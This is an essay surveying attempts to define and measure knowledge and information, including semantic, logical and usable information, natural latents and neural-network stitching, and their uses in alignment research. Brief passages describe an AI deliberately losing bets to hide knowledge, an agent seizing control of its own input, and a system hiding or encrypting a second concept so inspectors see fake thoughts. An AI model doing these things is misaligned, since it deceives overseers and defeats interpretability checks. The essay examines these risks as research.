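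Flint turns this into a test. A computer-driven go-kart uses a camera to plan its route through a right turn. Just as it enters the turn, we swap the right turn for a left turn. The kart is already committed to a route for the right turn, so it does worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. The average loss over many such swaps measures how much the kart had learned about its surroundings.

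Suppose the planning kart normally takes 10 seconds to get through the left turn but takes 14 after the swap, a loss of 4 seconds. A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. It might take 20 seconds with or without the swap, so it loses nothing. Adding a data recorder to the simpler kart doesn't change its driving, so the recordings correctly earn no credit in the test.

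The test misses knowledge that nobody uses. If a ship's crew map a coastline but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map, the test detects no knowledge. Flint thinks this is wrong, because anyone who had boarded the ship could have watched the crew draw an accurate map.

One reply is that the same argument would apply to the data recorder, since someone could retrieve it and see accurate recordings. On this reply, the map and the recorder may differ in how much computation a reader needs. A navigator can use the map almost at once but would have to work out the shape of the racetrack from the recordings. The amount of computation seems a better explanation than whether anyone happened to use the map or the recordings, and it is what matters for logical facts.

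### Replies in the comments

A commenter on the posts proposed starting with the simplest definition, that knowledge is mutual information, and adding conditions as needed, such as accessibility. Information would be accessible relative to a goal if it improved an object's ability to achieve that goal. If an event rearranges some of a sleeping person's cells without ever affecting what the person does, the cells carry information about the event, but it isn't accessible. The information in the marks on the computer's case would be inaccessible for the same reason. Flint was sympathetic but replied that this would require defining a goal in physical terms, which is much of what he was trying to do.

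Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, doubted that the case is a counterexample. If we don't know what else affected the case, we may learn very little from its marks. Varma compares this to a one-time pad, a way of encrypting a message by combining it with random bits. Let A be one bit of the message, B a random bit and C their exclusive or. If B is equally likely to be 0 or 1, we can't learn anything about A from C alone, but we can work out A if we also know B. The object's location corresponds to A, the other influences on the case to B, and the marks to C. Varma's reply shows that the amount of information in the case depends on the modeller. But it doesn't fully answer Flint, because a modeller who knew all the other influences could find a lot of information in the case, and the case would still not know where the object was.

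Another commenter noticed that the information in the case disappears if we measure less precisely, while the information in the computer's memory does not. This difference is useful in practice, but a crude instrument could also miss knowledge held in a tiny memory chip.

In a comment on Flint's opening post, the user duck_master instead accepted that the rock has knowledge, but argued that how much it has depends on how finely we describe it. Described as a quantum object, the rock stores details about human affairs that someone could recover by examining it for long enough. Described as an ordinary large object, it stores only such things as its rough composition and its biggest cracks. Another user, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, and duck_master answered that knowledge of a particular fact can be absent.

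Flint agreed that one could extract such information from the rock but wanted to identify information that is ready to use. He would be much more concerned if his robot vacuum cleaner had a sophisticated model of human psychology than if it had only recorded videos of people.

For abstract facts, duck_master proposed a different test, by which an agent knows a fact if it would give the right answer when asked, or would bet on it at very high odds. By this test, duck_master knows that 1 + 1 = 2 but not whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. An agent can also gain knowledge by calculating, as duck_master did by using a calculator to find that 384,384 × 20,201 = 7,764,941,184. The test works for logical facts, but Flint objected that an AI system might deliberately lose bets to hide what it knows.

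Later, duck_master suggested that knowledge is usable when its representation is simple enough. For instance, a computer that stores only scrambled codes of its observations can't use them without breaking the codes. Flint replied that simplicity alone can't explain what makes knowledge usable. Someone could record the moon's path over many nights by carving marks in a piece of wood. The marks are a very simple representation, but they are less useful than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics.

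Chloe Thompson proposed measuring the knowledge that a record r contains about x as K(x) − K(x|r), which is essentially the algorithmic mutual information between r and x. This measure would let us say that an inscribed rock from space contains knowledge without knowing how the inscription was made. But Thompson soon withdrew the suggestion because a short program may take a very long time to run.

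### Information that a system needs to persist

Flint and the commenters left open whose goals should determine which information is useful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use the system's own continued existence. In their theory, semantic information is the part of a system's information about its environment that makes a causal difference to whether the system persists. (Carnap and Bar-Hillel used the same term for what a sentence asserts.)

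To find that part, they compare what happens with what would happen if we scrambled the connection between the system and its surroundings. Moving rocks to different fields hardly affects how many crumble within a year, and moving hurricanes to other places with warm water and cool air makes little difference over an hour. But birds that have hidden food would be more likely to die if we moved them to random forests, because their memories of where they hid it would no longer match their surroundings.

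Let X be the system's initial state and Y the environment's, and let V be the system's viability, a measure of how well it has kept itself going. Kolchinsky and Wolpert usually take V to be minus the entropy of the system's state, on the grounds that living things have to stay within a small range of states. The value of the information after a time τ is then

ΔV = V(actual, at time τ) − V(scrambled, at time τ)

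This shows how much difference all the information makes together. Scrambling only some of it shows how many bits are responsible for that difference. A function φ sorts the environment's states into groups, and the system can no longer distinguish between states in the same group. The amount of semantic information is the smallest value of I(X; φ(Y)) that leaves viability at time τ unchanged.

Suppose that food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a system knows which. It also has 1,000 bits of information about its environment that don't affect its survival. The mutual information is 1,001 bits, but only 1 bit is semantic.

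They also simulate an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five locations and knows exactly where the food is. The food is equally likely to be in any location, so the agent has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about it. The agent can immediately eat food in its own location or an adjacent one, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle locations. This groups the locations into {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The semantic information is the entropy of these groups, about 1.37 bits. The remaining 41% or so of the agent's information about the food makes no difference to its survival.

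Information can also be harmful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. Its information has a negative value, but the amount of semantic information is still positive because scrambling that information would change the bacterium's chances of survival.

This theory handles the marks on the computer's case well. Scrambling them wouldn't shorten the life of the case or the computer, so they carry no semantic information. But the computer's record of the object's location may not carry any either, since a computer doesn't usually need to find objects to keep running. The map on the sinking ship has the same problem as before. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow researchers to choose another measure of viability, such as how well the computer does its job, but then the researcher supplies the goal.

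### Extending the replies to logical facts

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory, the probabilities describe how the system and its environment vary together, so they are assigned by an outside modeller. Because a theorem doesn't vary, scrambling the connection between it and an agent changes nothing, and the semantic information is zero. Any reply that keeps Shannon's measure and only selects the useful part gives the same result, because there is no Shannon information between the agent and the theorem to select from.

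A more detailed physical description doesn't help either. We might find traces of human activity in the atoms of a rock, but not traces of the twin prime conjecture, since the rock would be the same whatever anyone supposed about primes. duck_master guessed that a rock knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true only if someone has inscribed a proof on it. A more detailed description can reveal the inscription, but it doesn't explain why a proof is more useful than a false statement of the same length.

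Varma's reply extends more naturally, because lacking computing time can have the same effect as not knowing the background. Suppose we encrypt a random million-bit message with the output of a pseudorandom generator that has a 128-bit seed. For a modeller with unlimited computing time, the message and its encrypted version share at least 999,872 bits of information. But if a predictor can't break the generator, the encrypted version is essentially no help in predicting the message, just as if we had encrypted it with truly random bits.

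Usable information is a precise measure of this kind of accessibility, and it can increase when a computer turns recordings into a model. This accounts for Flint's data recorder, provided we have a population of recordings to average over.

Flint's swap test works for logical facts if we swap questions instead of turns. We give a program the number 7,614,829 and an hour to prepare for questions about its factors. Then we replace the number with another of the same size and demand an immediate answer. If the program does worse than it would have done after an hour with the new number, it had learned something from its calculations. The test avoids counterlogicals because we don't have to suppose that 271 fails to divide 7,614,829.

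For a single theorem, we could change the agent's belief instead of the theorem. Suppose a program has to factor 7,614,829, has time for 20 trial divisions and starts by trying a number stored in its memory. If the stored number is 271, the program succeeds. If we replace it with 277, the program fails, because it can't reach 271 in the remaining divisions. So the stored number affects whether the program succeeds. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling wouldn't detect this, because the number to be factored and its factors are fixed.

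But the program would succeed just as well if a random error had put 271 in its memory, and we would hardly say that it knew the factor before the first division. Dretske's account excludes such lucky guesses by requiring the belief to have the right kind of cause. He can say that the thermometer on his wall wouldn't show 72°F unless the room were at that temperature. The matching claim that the program wouldn't have stored 271 unless 271 were a factor is a counterlogical. We can avoid the counterlogical by checking how often the same process stores correct factors of other numbers, but the result then depends on which numbers we choose.

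## What the measures can do in alignment research

Researchers have proposed several uses for measures of information in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Flint wanted to define knowledge so that we could recognise machines that know more than we expect. A good measure might also help us find a concept inside a system, check whether two systems share it, or notice when a computation resembles a person.

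### Matching the parts of two world models

TsviBT defined logical information partly for use in ontology identification. A model's ontology is the set of things the world contains according to that model. Suppose an AI system values happy people and models the world as particles that obey classical mechanics. If it switches to a quantum model, it has to work out which parts of the new model correspond to happy people, or its goal will no longer refer to anything in the model.

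Some designs have a similar problem from the start. Solomonoff induction treats each program as a black box that outputs predictions. An agent that plans with such programs can't attach value to anything inside them. It sees only the rewards it receives, so it has a strong incentive to seize control of its own input.

TsviBT suggests that two parts of different models serve the same function when each is logically informative about the other. His example is a chair in a detailed physical model and a wire-frame simulation of the same chair. Both programs are deterministic, so their outputs share no Shannon information. But a predictor without enough time to run the physical model could use the wire-frame to guess what happens when someone tips the chair by 60 degrees. The match holds only for certain questions, since the wire-frame doesn't help predict whether the chair would burn.

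This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on how a program is written. A search algorithm might pass its data through dozens of functions that each make a small change, so that no single function looks like a search. A good enough predictor could still use the results of the whole chain to predict the results of an ordinary search.

But to use the measure, we first have to divide each model into parts. TsviBT considered defining a part as any small set of bits that a short pointer program can pick out. He doubts that this works, or that any general method can divide programs so that each thing they model has its own part. For example, a program might use the same code to move chairs and ladders, and keep the weights of all objects in one list. The search would also take an enormous amount of computation, because there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible programs of up to 100 bits, and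 each might pick out a different part.

Even a perfect match would not show what people value. The measure could pair chairs with chairs and people with people without indicating that the people matter more than the chairs. To find the valuable parts, someone would have to write down computations that exemplify them, and TsviBT considers that most of the problem.

Some values also depend on what would have happened otherwise. A player who beats a video game cares that the win screen would not have appeared without her effort. A game that always ends with the win screen produces the same result, so comparing actual results can't distinguish the two games. At best, then, we can use logical information to confirm that two parts match once we have found them, and people still have to specify what they value.

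### Computations that resemble a person

If an AI system models a person in enough detail, the model itself may be conscious and may suffer. Alignment researchers call this mindcrime. TsviBT considered preventing it with an overseer that has a reference simulation, H, of a particular person and vetoes any computation that is logically informative about H. Suppose H simulates Maria, and an agent is trying to predict how she will react to an offer. The overseer vetoes the agent's model of her if it is detailed enough to help a predictor work out what H will do.

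The first difficulty is that the overseer may have to run the computation to measure how informative its result is, which the test should prevent. The overseer could instead give the predictor every result the computation might have, but all except one of these are counterlogicals. The predictor might also simulate Maria while making its predictions.

A more basic limitation is that the test detects only resemblance to H. An agent could simulate a person who has never existed, or a mind quite unlike a human one, without giving the predictor much information about Maria. A stricter threshold might detect more simulated people, since human minds presumably have a lot in common, but it would also forbid harmless computations, such as a statistical summary of when people sleep. Even a high score doesn't show that a computation is conscious, because a program that replays recordings of Maria also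 provides information about her.

The result also depends on the predictor's speed. A predictor fast enough to run H gains nothing from any other computation, so an overseer that relied on that predictor would approve an exact copy of Maria. With a suitable predictor, the measure could detect some simulations of one person. To protect minds in general, we would need an account of which computations are conscious, so that the overseer could approve only those it knows to be safe.

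TsviBT also considered limiting how much logical information an agent can gain about a chosen subject, but he doesn't expect such limits to give a safety guarantee.

### Two concepts of one thing

Suppose we find the part of an AI system that matches our concept of a coffee cup. We might hope to tell from its activity when the system is making plans that involve coffee cups. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (TsviBT, 2022) describes an obstacle to this. A mind can have two separate concepts of one thing, so the system may be planning with one while the one we recognise is inactive.

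One of TsviBT's examples is a person with a brain injury who speaks as though she were blind but reaches straight for a cup's handle. She can explain that coffee cups hold a little less than a pint, but she uses a separate understanding of the cup in front of her to reach for it. An organisation may likewise use one idea of a subject in its press conferences and another in its decisions. An AI system could calculate how to move an object of a certain shape and density without connecting it to coffee. If developers punish a system for thinking about a subject, TsviBT expects that the system will by default develop another way to think about it.

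He grants that a search for high mutual logical information might expose blatant deception, in which a system displays fake thoughts using one concept and does its real thinking with a copy. But the copy could be incomplete, encrypted or spread across many skills. Or the system might rebuild it from other material only when needed, and an inspection at any other time would miss it.

This is a problem for any measure of informativeness, because each only scores things that someone has already chosen to compare. A high score for the concept we found is no evidence against a second one, which may score zero. For instance, a system could use a one-time pad to encrypt whether a cup is present, as in Varma's reply to Flint, so that two bits reveal the answer only when combined. If its memory holds 1,000 bits, we would have to test up to 499,500 pairs to find these two. Splitting the answer between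 three bits would raise this to about 166 million combinations.

Limiting the observer, as usable information does, creates a dilemma. A weak observer misses an encrypted concept that the system itself can decrypt. A strong one may recognise cups in the system's raw camera images, so any part that stores those images would seem to contain a concept of a cup. Flint's data recorder is an example of the same problem.

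A measure of information can therefore identify parts of a system from which an observer could learn about cups. To find out whether the system uses one of these parts, we have to change it and see whether the system's behaviour changes. If the system still reaches for the cup after we erase the concept we found, something else must be guiding it. If it stops reaching, it was using that concept in this case, but it may rely on a different one in other cases.

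### Natural latents

A different approach is to ask which concepts two agents are bound to share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a latent variable, a quantity in the agent's model that need not be directly observable. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

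- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: each observation alone determines Λ, so H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two separate regions of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it precisely from either region, and once we know it, the detailed state of one region gives us almost no information about the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that also meets the mediation condition. Bob's latent must contain anything the two observations have in common, and they have Alice's latent in common because each observation alone determines it. For example, let A, B and C be independent coin tosses, and suppose X₁ shows A and B while X₂ shows A and C. Then A is a natural latent. Bob might instead use A and B together as his latent, but he can't explain the connection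 between X₁ and X₂ without including A.

No weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

The theorem also covers approximate cases. If Bob's latent fails mediation by at most ε₁ bits and each observation leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

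H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails was more common), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. All biases are equally likely before any flips. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is 0 and anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

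Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. For the conjectures A and B, which share 0.28 bits according to one reasoner's probabilities, the obvious candidates all fail one condition or the other:

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.28 | 0 |
| Whether A is true | 0 | 0.72 |
| Whether A and B are true | 0 | 0.72 |

With an error of 0.72 bits, the theorem allows up to 1.44 bits of uncertainty about whether A is true. Since that question has an entropy of only 1 bit, the theorem guarantees nothing.

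Everyday concepts can also fail redundancy if we consider one instance at a time. A single roll of a die reveals little about its bias, so Wentworth and Lorell compare the first 500 rolls with the next 500. An earlier introduction, also called *Natural Latents*, suggests that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs. But we couldn't learn from one poodle how much dogs vary in size, so comparing large groups would probably be better here too.

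The choice of observations can matter even more. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either one shows which side they are on. But if we describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, only the midpoint shows which side they are on, and the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replies that the physical world strongly favours dividing things by location. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide their observations.

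Wentworth and Lorell had also believed that a separate proof let them present the theory in this form without losing generality. In an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they said that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem was still open.

### Shared concepts and computing cost

The theorem guarantees that a translation between two natural latents exists, but not that anyone can compute it. Critics of Wentworth's earlier work raised this objection in 2023, using the example of a one-way function f that never gives two inputs the same output. If Λ is a natural latent, so is f(Λ), since each determines the other. But if Alice's model contains Λ and Bob's contains f(Λ), she cannot feasibly recover her concept from his. She could look for a match by applying f to her own latent, but only if she knew f. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to cover how a mind encodes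 its concepts.

One later version replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, so it applies to individual strings and doesn't require shared probabilities. Λ meets the mediation condition if Λ plus one extra string per observation is a nearly shortest description of all the observations together. It meets the redundancy condition if, for each observation, Λ plus a single extra string is a nearly shortest description of that observation alone.

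For the two strings of 1,000 coin tosses that have their first 600 in common, the shared tosses are a natural latent. The shared tosses and both remaining sets of 400 together give a nearly shortest description of the pair, and the shared tosses with just one of those sets give a nearly shortest description of the string it belongs to.

If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents in this sense, with errors ε and ε′, then K(Λ|Λ′) is at most a constant multiple of ε + ε′ plus the logarithm of the strings' joint complexity. A short program can therefore compute either from the other, but it may be very slow. For example, if f is a one-way function, a short program can recover Λ from f(Λ) by trying every possible input, though this search is infeasible in practice.

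Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which Abram Demski explains in *Condensation*, is about how easily we can use stored information to answer questions. Demski describes an information desk whose clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The best arrangement minimises how much text the clerk has to fetch.

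Suppose a notebook on fluid mechanics needs 50 pages, one on population dynamics needs 40, and both rely on another 30 pages about differential equations. A visitor who asks about both subjects needs 150 pages if each notebook includes its own copy of the 30 pages, but only 120 if the equations have a separate notebook. A visitor who asks about only one subject needs 80 or 70 pages either way. It is therefore more efficient to store shared ideas separately. Eisenstat has proved that different nearly efficient arrangements contain approximately equivalent concepts.

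Condensation doesn't solve the problem of computational difficulty either, because it doesn't count the clerk's computation. A notebook could contain f(Λ) and an instruction to invert it, however much computation that takes. According to *Condensation and Relevance*, condensation and natural latents also both assume that agents already agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

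We can't repair the theorem just by replacing Shannon's measure with usable information. Wentworth and Lorell's proof relies on the chain rule, which usable information doesn't obey. The version for strings also needs a chain rule, and the chain rule for time-bounded complexity fails if one-way functions exist. The example of Λ and f(Λ) shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail too. A theorem for limited observers would need an extra condition, perhaps that both agents encode their latents in a form that is quick to translate.

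Logical facts are a separate problem for the probabilistic version. The 87,653rd digit of pi is a constant, so it is redundant in every pair of observations but explains no connection between them.

Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents will help people understand neural networks. Suppose Alice's concept of a die's bias is a natural latent between two batches of rolls. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that if a researcher finds activity in a network that also meets the two conditions for a natural latent, that activity must encode approximately what Alice means by the bias. This is an advantage over searching for any activity that is informative about the bias, because the conditions specify what the activity must contain and what it must leave out. The researcher still has to choose the observations, find the activity and compute the translation. A match also doesn't show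 that the network uses that activity to make decisions, or that it has no second concept of the bias.

### Reading neural networks

In a typical neural network, each layer computes its values from the previous layer's values. By the data processing inequality, no layer can hold more Shannon information about a fact than the input does. If every layer is reversible, all the layers hold the same amount. Shannon's measure is therefore of little use for finding where a network computes a fact.

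Usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Suppose the input consists of two random bits, a and b, and we want to predict their exclusive or. With a and b alone, a linear classifier achieves its lowest average penalty by giving each answer a probability of 0.5, so a and b carry 0 bits of usable information for it. If the next layer also computes the product ab, the exclusive or is a + b − 2ab, and the classifier can predict it almost perfectly. The usable information rises to about 1 bit, while the Shannon information is 1 bit in both layers.

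*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses the measure to compare networks. It builds on model stitching, an existing technique in which the first layers of one network process an image, a small trained map (the stitcher) translates their output, and the later layers of a second network use the translation to classify the image. If the second network's average penalty is 0.5 bits with its own early layers and 0.7 bits with the stitcher's output, its own early layers provide 0.2 bits of usable information about the answer beyond what the first network's layers provide. This figure depends on which stitchers the researchers allow.

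One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition networks with 14 different designs. For each pair, it measured how much of the second network's accuracy remained after stitching. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other, so success in one direction doesn't show that two layers contain the same information.

They also measured how much of the variance in one layer's activity could be reconstructed from the other's (R²). They used three families of maps, each including the one before. The first allowed only approximate rotations and reflections, the second also allowed uniform scaling, and the third allowed any linear map plus a constant. For every pair of layers, similarity was higher with a more flexible family. Whether two layers seem unrelated or nearly identical may therefore depend on which maps the observer can use.

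When each layer could reconstruct the other almost perfectly, stitching nearly always preserved more than 95% of the accuracy. But accuracy often remained that high even when reconstruction was poor. Networks can therefore support the same answers while encoding the images differently. The similarity between layers also depended on which answers were required. Almudévar and Ortega took networks trained to distinguish 100 kinds of object and tested them on 20 broader groups. Apart from a few exceptions, which they attribute to training noise, pairs of layers were at least as similar on the 20 groups as on the 100 kinds.

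Researchers often compare networks with standard similarity scores instead of training a map for each pair. Almudévar and Ortega tested whether such scores track usable information under the second family of maps. CKA and RSA tracked it closely, with R² values of 0.937 and 0.912, and SVCCA tracked it less closely, at 0.650. This test covered only simple fully connected networks. The study as a whole included no transformers, the design behind most language models, and made no comparisons between convolutional and fully connected networks.

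To turn usable information into a measure of similarity, Almudévar and Ortega had to choose the stitchers and the task. They consider this freedom useful because it lets researchers decide what "similar" means for a given purpose. It is also a risk for safety research, since a concept can look absent only because the chosen stitchers are too simple to reveal it.

Measuring usable information also does not show whether a network acts on what an observer can read from it. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) describes a direct test, activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another run. The study compared patches from runs about the same item of knowledge with control patches that involved the same relation but a different item. For example, if the item is the capital of France, a control might involve the capital of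 Spain.

Between 40% and 50% of the way through the model's layers, patches from the same item recovered the model's behaviour only 0.02 better than the controls did. In the final quarter of the layers, the advantage was 0.80. This is evidence that the late states contain item-specific information that affects what the model does. No measure of information could establish this without an intervention. The result doesn't rule out a conceptual Doppelgänger, since the model might still reach the same answers in a different way in untested situations.
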